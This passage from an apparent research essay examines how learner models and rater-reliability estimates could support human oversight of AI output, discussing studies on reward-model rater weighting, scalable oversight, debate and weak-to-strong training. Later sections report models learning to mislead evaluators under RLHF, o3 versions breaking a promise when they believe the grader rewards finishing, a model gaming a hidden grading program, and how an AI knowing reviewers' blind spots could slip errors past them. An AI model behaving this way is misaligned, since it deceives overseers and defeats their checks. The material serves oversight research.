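Now suppose that half of the outputs test a reviewer's knowledge of citations and half test statistics. One reviewer is right 95% of the time on citations and 55% on statistics, and a second reviewer is the other way round. Both are right 75% of the time overall, so a single weight per person treats them as equals, and the firm has to toss a coin whenever they disagree. On any output, both are right with probability 0.95 × 0.55 = 0.52, and they disagree with probability 0.455. The firm is therefore right

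0.5225 + 0.455 / 2 = 0.75

or 75% of the time, no more often than either reviewer alone. With separate weights for each skill, the specialist's vote counts 2.94 and the other reviewer's 0.20. The firm follows the specialist and is right 95% of the time.

This is the strongest reason to prefer a learner model to a single accuracy figure, but the example favours the learner model because the gap between the reviewers is so wide. With ten gold items of each kind, the firm would identify the right specialist about 99% of the time. If the reviewers were right 80% and 75% of the time on a skill, the firm would pick the better one only about 60% of the time from ten items each. The firm also needs to know which skill an output tests. If it labels 80% of outputs correctly and follows the specialist in the labelled skill, its accuracy is 87%.

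### Weighting in the training of language models

The published methods for training language models use simpler estimates than knowledge tracing, and most describe each rater with one or two numbers. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for differences in how raters use a scale from 0 to 100. A reward model gives each answer a number r, and the method predicts a rater's score for that answer with a straight line, ar + b. The offset b reflects the rater's generosity, and the slope a how strongly the rater's scores respond to r. Because a line fitted to a handful of ratings is unreliable, the method pulls each rater's slope and offset towards the average rater's, which statisticians call *shrinkage*:

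estimate = ω × (rater's own value) + (1 − ω) × (average value)

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² measures how much raters truly differ, and V is the sampling variance of this rater's own value. Suppose the average slope is 6, a new rater's scores give a slope of 10, τ² is 4 and V is 12. Then ω is 0.25 and the estimated slope is 7. If the rater provides five times as many ratings and the scores still give 10, V falls to 2.4 and the estimate rises to 8.5.

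Raj tested the method on 1,394 people in PRISM and treated each person's own scores on held-out answers as the truth. Fitting a single line for everyone gave a root mean squared error of 25.5 points. Fitting a separate line for each person reduced the error to 23.7 without shrinkage and 23.3 with shrinkage, the latter 8.58% lower than the single line's error. Shrinking only the offsets, with a common slope, reduced the error by 7.46%, so most of the gain comes from correcting for how severely each person rates. The method needs about five ratings per person and did worse than the single line with three.

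The method can reduce error without improving the verdicts. If a rater always gives high scores to answers with fabricated references, the method learns to predict those high scores. The correction also keeps the answers in the same order because it is a rising line, and the reward model picked the preferred answer in 68.34% of pairs both before and after it. The corrected scores can still affect training methods that use the size of the gap between answers' scores. The effect on error also depends on the base model. On another data set, where Raj grouped the scores by prompt instead of by rater, the method reduced error by 42% with one base model and increased it by 171% with another.

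Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, come closer to weighting votes. They use the Dawid-Skene method to estimate how reliable each rater is and which answer in each pair is better, and they discard pairs whose most probable label is a tie. The remaining pairs count for more in training if reliable raters agree on them. A pair has a weight of 0.88 if five equally reliable raters agree on it and 0.51 if they split three to two.

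They tested this on MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, and on 11,824 comparisons from HelpSteer2. They compared it with three standard methods that train a language model directly on preferred and rejected answers and count every rater's vote equally. Because there were no true labels to check against, the researchers measured how often an automated judge preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-4's. On MultiPref, the win rate adjusted for answer length rose in all six combinations of training method and base model, by 0.9 to 7.0 percentage points. On a second benchmark with harder questions, it rose in four of the six and fell slightly in two.

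It is unclear how much of this gain comes from knowing which raters are reliable. The method classed 29% of MultiPref's pairs as ties, compared with 12% under equal voting, so it trained on fewer contested pairs. HelpSteer2 does not identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of annotations as if it were one person. Length-adjusted win rates rose there too, although each of these "raters" may have been many people. Discarding contested pairs could explain part of both results. The researchers tried discarding pairs on which raters reported low confidence, and this helped less. A stricter test would discard as many pairs as the method did, choosing those with the closest votes.

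#### Minority views

Discarding a contested pair loses little if the minority is mistaken, but if the minority has different tastes, it removes a comparison that shows them. Huang and colleagues assume one true preference behind each comparison, though they describe it as a statistical summary rather than an objectively correct answer. Raj's method has a milder form of the problem because it pulls people with few ratings most strongly towards the average. It made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters, and Raj recommends a separate check on minority raters where unusual views matter.

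A developer can reduce the problem by applying rater weights only to factual judgements and deciding separately whose preferences to follow. In their survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues regard the second decision as the central statistical challenge. The developer could aim for the average person's preferences, those of a subgroup, or each user's own, but better estimates of rater reliability do not determine which it should choose.

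### Sending each item to the right person

If the firm sends citations to the citation specialist and statistics to the statistics specialist, it needs only one verdict per output and gets the same 95% accuracy with half the work. The work may not divide so evenly, though. If 80% of the outputs test citations and each specialist can judge only half of the total, the statistics specialist has to judge citations in 30% of all outputs, and overall accuracy falls to 83%.

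When one reviewer is better at everything, the firm should use that reviewer where their advantage is greatest, which may not be where they are most accurate.

| | Citations | Statistics |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 95% | 85% |
| Second reviewer | 80% | 50% |

If each reviewer has to take one kind of work and the two kinds are equally common, average accuracy is 72.5% when the first reviewer gets citations and 82.5% when the first reviewer gets statistics.

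#### Asking a less reliable rater

For training a reward model, the most accurate rater is not always the best one to ask. Recall that a rater's β, also called rationality, multiplies the gap between two answers' rewards. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, found that less rational raters are often more informative, because their mistakes show how close two answers are. In the usual formula, one choice provides this much Fisher information about the gap:

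β² × P × (1 − P)

where P is the chance of picking the better answer. For a gap of 1, a rater with a β of 2 has a P of 88% and provides 0.42 units of information. A rater with a β of 10 has a P of 99.995% and provides only 0.005, because this rater would almost certainly make the same choice if the gap were 3. The choice shows which answer is better but hardly how much better.

The argument depends on raters making more mistakes when the answers are closer in quality. Mistakes from boredom would not reveal how far apart the answers are. Barnett and colleagues also assume that the developer knows each rater's β. If a firm only needs to know whether to approve a report, it should still ask the reviewer who is most likely to be right.

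#### Tests of choosing the rater

In *The Expertise Problem*, by Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), β varies with the question as well as the rater. They trained programs on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and walking, with feedback from four simulated teachers, each with a speciality. The simulator's own reward served as the truth. Sending each question to the best-suited teacher instead of a random one raised the average final reward from 396 to 756 for pole balancing and from 259 to 890 for walking. There were only five runs of each, and the pole-balancing results varied widely. The software was also given each teacher's exact speciality, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman say is not feasible with real people, so the figures show how much perfect skill estimates might help.

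*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) also accounts for the time that questions take. Its simulated system recommends conferences to a student who wants relevant papers. Each day the system either recommends a conference or asks a professor to compare two types of paper, and it plans ahead to decide whether a question is worth a day without a recommendation. A version that could choose which professor to ask learned the simulation's true relevance scores much more accurately than a version that was given a professor at random.

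The comparison was easy to win because the simpler methods in the experiment, which collected all their feedback in advance, could ask only one of the three professors. That professor preferred a paper type worth 8 points to one worth 1 point only 52% of the time, little better than another professor, who answered at random. Freedman and colleagues also assume that all the professors share the same values, so their method would treat a professor with different tastes as less rational.

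The best test on human ratings is by Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They took 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, sorted the raters into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics, and estimated β for each combination of group and topic. Their method then chose 5,000 comparisons and the groups to judge them, aiming to minimise the uncertainty in the reward model. To evaluate each trained reward model, they had it pick the best of two to four answers to a question, then looked up the score out of 100 that a person had given the answer it picked.

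| What the method chose | Average score, batches of 50 | Average score, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons and raters | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Raters only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Comparisons only | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Neither (random) | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Choosing both beat random choice by 1.0 points in one setting and 0.5 in the other. Choosing only the raters helped in one setting and did slightly worse than random choice in the other. The gains are small, and Liu and colleagues estimated β for groups, not individuals. Each comparison in PRISM also comes from one person, so the data can't be used to test whether a better-suited rater would have judged it differently.

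Assigning outputs by estimated skill also makes future estimates worse. A reviewer who is never given statistics cannot show that they have since learned it. If only one specialist judges citations, nobody will notice the kinds of error that specialist always misses. The firm therefore needs to send a random share of outputs to other reviewers, accepting some loss of accuracy on those outputs to get better estimates.

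### Flagging verdicts that are probably wrong

The same estimates can help a manager decide which verdicts to recheck. Let π be the share of outputs that are flawed, H the chance that this reviewer would reject a flawed output of this kind, and F the chance that they would reject a sound one. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an approval is wrong,

π(1 − H) / [π(1 − H) + (1 − π)(1 − F)]

and the probability that a rejection is wrong,

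(1 − π)F / [(1 − π)F + πH]

The Rasch model can estimate H, the probability that a reviewer catches a flaw, from the difference between the reviewer's skill (θ) and the difficulty of spotting a flaw in this kind of output (b). Bayesian knowledge tracing could instead estimate H as the probability that the reviewer will catch the next error of this kind. If a reviewer has a θ of 2 and wrongly rejects 5% of sound outputs, the Rasch model predicts that they will catch 88% of flaws in easy outputs (b = 0) and 27% in hard ones (b = 3).

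| Share of outputs that are flawed | Approval wrong, easy | Approval wrong, hard | Rejection wrong, easy | Rejection wrong, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11% | 43% | 5% | 16% |
| 5% | 0.7% | 3.9% | 52% | 78% |
| 0.5% | 0.06% | 0.4% | 92% | 97% |

When 5% of outputs are flawed, an approval of a hard output is about six times as likely to be wrong as an approval of an easy one, so the manager should recheck the hard ones first. But only one in 26 approvals of hard outputs is wrong, so flagging them all produces 25 false alarms for every error. If 0.5% of outputs are flawed, it produces about 260. Rechecking may still be worthwhile if a missed flaw does enough harm.

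The number of rechecks also depends on who does them. A second reviewer with the same 27% catch rate would have to recheck about 96 approvals to find one flaw, even if the two reviewers' errors were independent. If both reviewers miss the same kinds of flaws, the second won't find any that the first missed. Rechecking needs someone with different or stronger skills, and the skill estimates can help the manager choose that person.

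Disagreement between reviewers is a much better sign of a wrong verdict than one reviewer's record. Suppose the first reviewer approves a hard output and a more skilled colleague rejects it. The colleague catches 73% of flaws in hard outputs and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones. If 5% of outputs are flawed, the rejection raises the probability that the approval was wrong from 3.9% to 37%. Huang and colleagues use the same calculation to infer the better answer in each pair. The calculation assumes that reviewers' errors are independent and that the figure for π, the share of outputs that are flawed, is reliable. If many flaws go unnoticed, that figure is too low, and so is every estimated probability that an approval was wrong.

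Flags can also change how reviewers work. At a 5% flaw rate, just over half of this reviewer's rejections of easy outputs are wrong, although the reviewer catches 88% of the flaws. If a manager counts each overturned rejection against the reviewer, the reviewer will learn to approve more, and the firm will miss more flaws. The manager can avoid this by treating a flag only as a reason to look at the output again.

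## Whether learner models can help people oversee AI that exceeds them

Gold items need trusted answers, which are scarce in scalable oversight. A learner model would help there if five premises hold:

1. Skill at oversight divides into components that recur from one task to the next.
2. Judgements on items with known answers reveal which components an overseer has.
3. The estimates stay accurate on work whose right answer nobody knows.
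4. They stay accurate when developers train the AI on the overseer's approval, or when another AI helps the overseer.
5. They predict the overseer's errors better than simpler measures do, such as average accuracy on gold items.

### Skills that recur and can be tested

There is good evidence that narrow checks rely on separate skills that can be tested. Many developers who can spot one kind of security flaw miss a related one, and a handful of planted errors is enough to find a large gap in someone's skills.

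Judging advanced AI also takes broader skills. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, considers what could go wrong if AI agents did most of the research on AI safety. It describes some of the skills people would need, such as deciding how much a test result reveals about an AI's behaviour after release and combining many results that share hidden assumptions.

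Suppose ten papers each report evidence that is twice as likely if a new AI is safe than if it is not. Starting from even odds, ten independent papers raise the odds of safety to 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. If all ten rest on the same piece of evidence, the odds are only 2 to 1, or 67%. People need the skill of noticing such overlap whenever they weigh a body of research. A firm could test this skill with invented papers whose connections are known to the firm. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a similar test for AI agents, using sets of correlated events.

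It is much harder to test how well someone judges what a result implies about a future AI, because no one knows the right answers yet.

### From checkable work to work nobody can check

Under the Rasch model from item response theory, a reviewer with a skill θ of 2 catches 27% of flaws with a difficulty b of 3, but only 5% of those with a b of 5. Psychometricians estimate b from the share of people who get an item right, which requires knowing the right answer. A firm can therefore measure a reviewer's skill precisely and still not know how often the reviewer is right about work that nobody can check.

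AI developers face the same problem when they train a model on easy tasks and hope that it will do well on hard ones, which researchers call *easy-to-hard generalisation*. Lang and Forré mention that a developer could show people only behaviour they can evaluate correctly and rely on the AI to apply what it learns to harder tasks. But Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can measure whether the AI has done this without being able to judge the harder tasks.

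Researchers can at least study transfer on tasks where they know all the answers. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used the Rasch model and the results of thousands of language models to rank the questions in six test sets by difficulty, and divided each set into ten levels. They then trained language models on one level and tested them on the others. Transfer weakened as the gap between levels grew, and with a large gap the trained model sometimes did worse than one without that training. By their account, a 2024 study by Hase and colleagues had found better transfer, with training on easy data working almost as well on hard questions as training on hard data.

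Kordi and colleagues also compared their difficulty rankings with human measures such as school grade and expert ratings, and mostly found little or no correlation. An overseer therefore can't assume that an AI is reliable on the parts of a task that look easy to people, which affects where a firm should plant its gold items.

Results can also fail to transfer because the test data are too clean. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for getting true answers out of a language model on tasks where people cannot supply reliable labels. One method learned to recognise truth from simple statements comparing two numbers, and then had to identify correct solutions to school mathematics problems. The researchers made the data more realistic by adding distracting features, such as a remark that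 a character agreed with one of the solutions, making one kind of answer much more common than the other, and mixing in political claims that have no objectively right answer. No method did reliably well on any of these challenges, and combining methods helped only partly.

Both studies concern language models, and people may transfer skills differently. Someone who understands why a check works may be able to adapt it to harder material, although in the tutoring studies, students' skills carried over only partly, even to very similar tests. Still, gold items could easily have the same defects as clean training data. A firm would get a better estimate from items that include persuasive wrong answers, a realistic share of sound work, and some questions where the right response is "I can't tell".

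#### Agreement among safety researchers

Choosing between proposals for AI safety research is a real example of work without an answer key, since nobody knows in advance which proposals will succeed. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) introduces a test of this skill. An AI model wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Each proposal was scored by four researchers, first alone and then again after discussing it in pairs. The test has 92 pairs of proposals. The "right" answer for each pair is the preference of one researcher who was strongly confident after the discussion and whose two scores differed by at least two points.

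Researchers who had not taken part in that discussion agreed with these answers an estimated 77% of the time. Of the AI models tested, Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, at 60%, and the others were statistically indistinguishable from chance.

The 77% measures agreement, which is compatible with very different levels of accuracy. If one proposal in each pair is better and researchers make independent mistakes, two researchers who are each right 87% of the time will agree 77% of the time. But suppose on three pairs in ten, a mistaken assumption shared by the whole field makes each of them wrong 87% of the time. They would still agree 77% of the time, but each would be right about only 65% of all the pairs. A learner model fitted to these answers would estimate how well a researcher predicts colleagues' opinions, and could not distinguish the two cases.

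The recorded discussions also show how much of this skill a learner model could represent. Baig and colleagues had a language model sort the reasons for disagreement. In 9% of cases, one researcher did not know about relevant earlier work, which resembles a missing knowledge component. In another 17%, one had misread the proposal, which is a slip. But 23% came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views on how much importance, tractability and novelty should count. Later results may settle some of the disagreements about expectations, but those about how to weigh the criteria are partly about values, which no answer key can settle.

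The researchers agreed with the other pair of researchers more often when they were strongly confident. Across all judgements, agreement was 53% before the discussions and 49% after them. Among strongly confident judgements, it rose from 59% to 68%. Only 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion were strongly confident, so the gain is uncertain, and a firm that relied on such judgements would have no opinion on most proposals. For work that nobody can check, learning when to trust an overseer's confidence may be more useful than estimating the overseer's average accuracy.

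#### Forecasts and expert checks

Forecasters also make judgements long before anyone can check them. In 2022, 169 experts and experienced forecasters estimated risks to humanity and answered questions about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, also from the institute, reports no correlation between accuracy on such short-run questions and beliefs about existential risk. Giving more weight to the most accurate forecasters would therefore do little to settle the disagreement about long-term risk. The result doesn't show whether those forecasters will also be more accurate in the long run.

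A firm can get closer to a real test by using work that specialists can check but its ordinary reviewers cannot, a design that Bowkis and colleagues recommend for research on oversight. The firm would fit a learner model to junior reviewers' verdicts on easy reports, use the model to predict which errors they will miss in harder ones, and ask specialists to mark the results. Repeating this at several levels of difficulty would show how quickly the predictions get worse. The firm would still be extrapolating beyond the level that the specialists can check.

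### When developers train the AI on the overseer's approval

A skill estimate describes how a reviewer handles the errors AI systems made at the time of the test. Training an AI on reviewers' approval changes those errors, and Bowkis and colleagues expect it to concentrate the AI's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of citation errors and 20% of statistical errors, and an AI's errors are 80% citation and 20% statistical. The reviewer catches 76% of the AI's errors. If training then removes the same share of each kind of error that the reviewer catches, two thirds of the remaining errors are statistical, and the reviewer catches 43% of all that remain. After a second round of this training, the reviewer catches 24%, although the reviewer's skills have not changed.

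Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the effect on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. For the passage task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from a public website. For the programming task, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how the students checked code.

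| Share of wrong outputs that people approved | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly made the models more accurate, and the evaluators tried just as hard. Those who checked programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But its wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, and they were harder to read. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. A learner model might have correctly recorded that an evaluator could recognise that mistake, but the skill had become less useful.

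#### The failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the original study's code. During training, the software cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models never saw the passages, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The software also cut short about a third of the programming problems. The original study's first author replied that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole text either, but the original paper does not mention this choice.

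Chandna and colleagues reran the passage task with the general reward model, this time supplying the full text and using a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they reintroduced the missing-text problems but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell while the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the lack of learning, but perhaps not all of the original result. They did not retest the other two settings or repeat the study with people, and they still consider the underlying risk plausible.

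The human data still show that people can become worse judges of an AI's work without losing any skill, since evaluators approved more of the trained models' wrong outputs. But the experiment is poor evidence of how often normal training has this effect.

#### Siding with the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence that training can make a model attend to whoever scores it. The study examined versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one experiment, the first copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while the second copy's said the reverse. If the copies behave differently, the model's behaviour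 depends on what it believes about the grader.

Both copies then worked on a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. With a late version of o3, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 87% of the time, and the other copy did so 9% of the time. With an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The researchers ran similar experiments on harmless choices of coding style. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the late version sided with the grader more than the early one did, but behaviour changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

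These graders were automated, so the study does not show that o3 had learned the weaknesses of human raters. But a model that adapts to its beliefs about a grader could presumably also adapt to its beliefs about a person whose approval determines its reward. Its errors might then shift as soon as it learned something new about that person, without the slow selection in the citation example.

### How a map of blind spots could be misused

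A learner model that predicts which errors an overseer will miss can also be used to get errors past that overseer. Suppose a firm has two reviewers. One misses 10% of citation errors and 80% of statistical errors, and the other misses 80% of citation errors and 10% of statistical errors. An AI that knows these rates and who will review its work can get 80% of its errors through by making the kind that reviewer usually misses. If the firm assigns reviewers at random and keeps the assignment secret, either kind of error gets through only 45% of the time, even if the AI knows the rates.

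An AI could see the profiles by accident, for example if an agent opens a company file that contains them or if they end up in training data. Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which a model found a hidden grading program and added an irrelevant pattern to its code because the program checked for it. They chose the case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Their main experiments show that documents in the training data can change what a model believes about its grader and how it behaves. No one in these experiments gave a model a profile of a real reviewer, so the danger of a model seeing one is an inference.

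A well-meaning developer could cause a similar problem by using the skill estimates to decide how much each approval adds to the AI's reward. Training will then favour errors in areas where the estimates are too high, even if the AI never sees the estimates. It is safer to use the estimates to choose what to recheck and to keep the results of those rechecks out of the reward, though developers then give up a way of improving the training signal.

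People can misuse the profiles too. A manager under pressure to release a product could send a doubtful report to the reviewer least likely to object. An outside auditor could prevent this by holding the profiles and checking who reviewed what. The firm should also keep some kinds of planted error secret from everyone who builds or trains the AI, so that the firm can notice if performance improves only on the known kinds.

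### When AI helps the overseer

AI assistance also changes what a reviewer's verdicts mean, even if the assistant is honest. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), professional translators marked errors in German translations and scored each passage out of 100. When they had assistance, a system based on GPT-4 marked possible errors first, and the translators kept, removed or added marks.

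| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked per passage | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Seconds per passage | 58 | 52 |
| Planted errors marked | 56% | 71% |
| Damaged version scored lower than the original | 86% | 76% |

The last two rows come from passages in which the researchers replaced some words with nonsense and made sure the AI did not mark it. The translators with AI help marked the nonsense more often, so they were not simply accepting the AI's suggestions. But they were less likely to give the damaged version a lower score. They also kept 84% of the AI's marks in the document just before one of these passages and 73% in the document just after it, which suggests seeing the AI miss an obvious error made them more sceptical.

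When the AI marked no errors, the translators usually added no marks of their own. Zouhar and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI overlooked few errors. The translators may also have searched less carefully when they saw no marks. The planted nonsense counts against that explanation, but it was much more obvious than an ordinary mistranslation.

The main difficulty for a learner model is separating the reviewer's skill from the assistant's. If an assistant flags 80% of the errors of some kind, and a reviewer who knows nothing about them accepts 84% of its flags, the reviewer will mark 67% of the errors. In Bayesian knowledge tracing, that 67% becomes the guess rate. With a slip rate of 0.1, one correct answer then raises the estimated probability of skill from 0.4 to 0.47, compared with 0.86 for an unassisted written answer. A firm that kept using the guess rate for unassisted answers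 would mistake the assistant's knowledge for the reviewer's.

The remedy is to plant errors that the assistant does not flag, to test whether reviewers can find errors by themselves, and false flags on sound work, to test whether they can reject bad advice. A firm would have to repeat both tests after each major update to the assistant, because the assistant's mistakes will change.

### Comparison with average accuracy

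Tutoring research gives little reason to assume that a learner model will beat a simple average, and the published gains from weighting raters are small. But the citation example shows where separate skill estimates could be useful. After one round of training, a batch of work with 100 errors contains about 33 citation errors and 67 statistical errors. The reviewer catches 30 of the citation errors and 13 of the statistical ones.

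A firm that knows only the reviewer's old average of 76% would divide the 43 errors caught by 0.76 and estimate that the batch contained 57. With a separate catch rate for each kind of error, it would divide the 30 caught errors of one kind by 0.9 and the 13 of the other by 0.2, for a total of 98. The change in the mix of errors made the old average wrong but did not affect the separate rates.

This advantage comes from separating the kinds of error, which a firm can do with two averages and no knowledge tracing. It also depends on errors of each kind staying as easy to spot as before. If training makes the AI's statistical errors subtler, so that the reviewer catches only 3 of the 67, the separate rates give an estimate of 48 errors and the old average gives 43, both badly wrong. The programs in Wen and colleagues' study seem to have changed in this way too, because after training they were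 harder to read and better at passing simple tests.

### Critique, debate and weak-to-strong training

Other approaches to scalable oversight try to make the overseer's task easier or to rely less on the overseer. Learner models could support these approaches but probably have less potential at present.

#### Critique and debate

In *critique*, an AI points out possible flaws in another AI's work, so the overseer only has to judge whether each complaint is right instead of finding the flaws. OpenAI's CriticGPT caught far more planted bugs than paid human reviewers did, so critique can immediately make up for a skill the overseer lacks, while a learner model can only detect that the skill is missing.

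Critics also raise false alarms, so a learner model could estimate how well a reviewer tells false alarms from real flaws for each kind of complaint. The firm would then know when a critic's help is enough and when it also needs a different reviewer.

In *debate*, two AI models argue for opposite conclusions before a human judge, and each can win by exposing the other's mistakes. Ideally, they narrow their disagreement to a single step that the judge can evaluate. If an argument has 1,000 steps, halving the disputed part ten times isolates one. The judge never has to understand the whole argument, so the method could in principle work for AI far more capable than the judge. Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debates between more persuasive language models led human judges, who could not read the whole text under discussion, to more truthful answers.

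Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing forms of debate are enough for judging whether an AI is safe. Some of the final steps would still require difficult judgements that experts disagree about, such as how relevant an experiment is. Debate also works best for arguments that build step by step to a conclusion, and it has no good way to combine many uncertain pieces of evidence that share assumptions, as in the example of the ten papers.

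A learner model could help with the first of these problems. Suppose a judge evaluates 95% of ordinary steps correctly but only 55% of statistical ones. A debater defending a false conclusion then has reason to steer the dispute towards statistics, where the judge is close to guessing. If the firm knows the judge's profile, it can pass the statistical steps to a statistician, as long as the debaters cannot see the profile. The model does not solve the problem of combining evidence, although it could help the firm choose judges who are good at noticing shared assumptions.

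#### Weak-to-strong training

In *weak-to-strong training*, developers train a capable model on labels from a weaker supervisor and hope that it ends up better than the supervisor. Researchers usually study this with two AI models, which Anthropic describes as a weak "teacher" and a stronger "student". They measure success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

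If the teacher is right 60% of the time, a student trained on correct labels is right 80%, and a student trained by the teacher is right 75%, the method has recovered three quarters of the 20-point gap between the first two.

This method is attractive because nobody has to check the hardest work. A capable student may already have the relevant knowledge and need only imperfect labels to indicate which task to perform. In that case, overseers don't need to become as competent as the AI. But developers can calculate the gap only on tasks with known answers, so they also have to assume that the method will work on tasks without them.

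Whether a student can become more accurate than its human teacher depends largely on whether the teacher's errors are random. Suppose the teacher labels 20% of the examples wrongly. A student that learns the general pattern can still be right every time if the mistakes are random. But if they are all of one kind, such as approving every report with a misused statistic, the student may learn that misused statistics are acceptable and be right only 80% of the time.

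A learner model can help most in this second case, because it estimates which kinds of label a person is likely to get wrong. A developer could pay a specialist to relabel the examples in a known blind spot, or remove them and train the student on the rest. If they are removed, the student has to work out the missing cases from its own knowledge, which may fail, but it is no longer trained on the overseer's mistakes. Errors from undiscovered blind spots would stay in the data.
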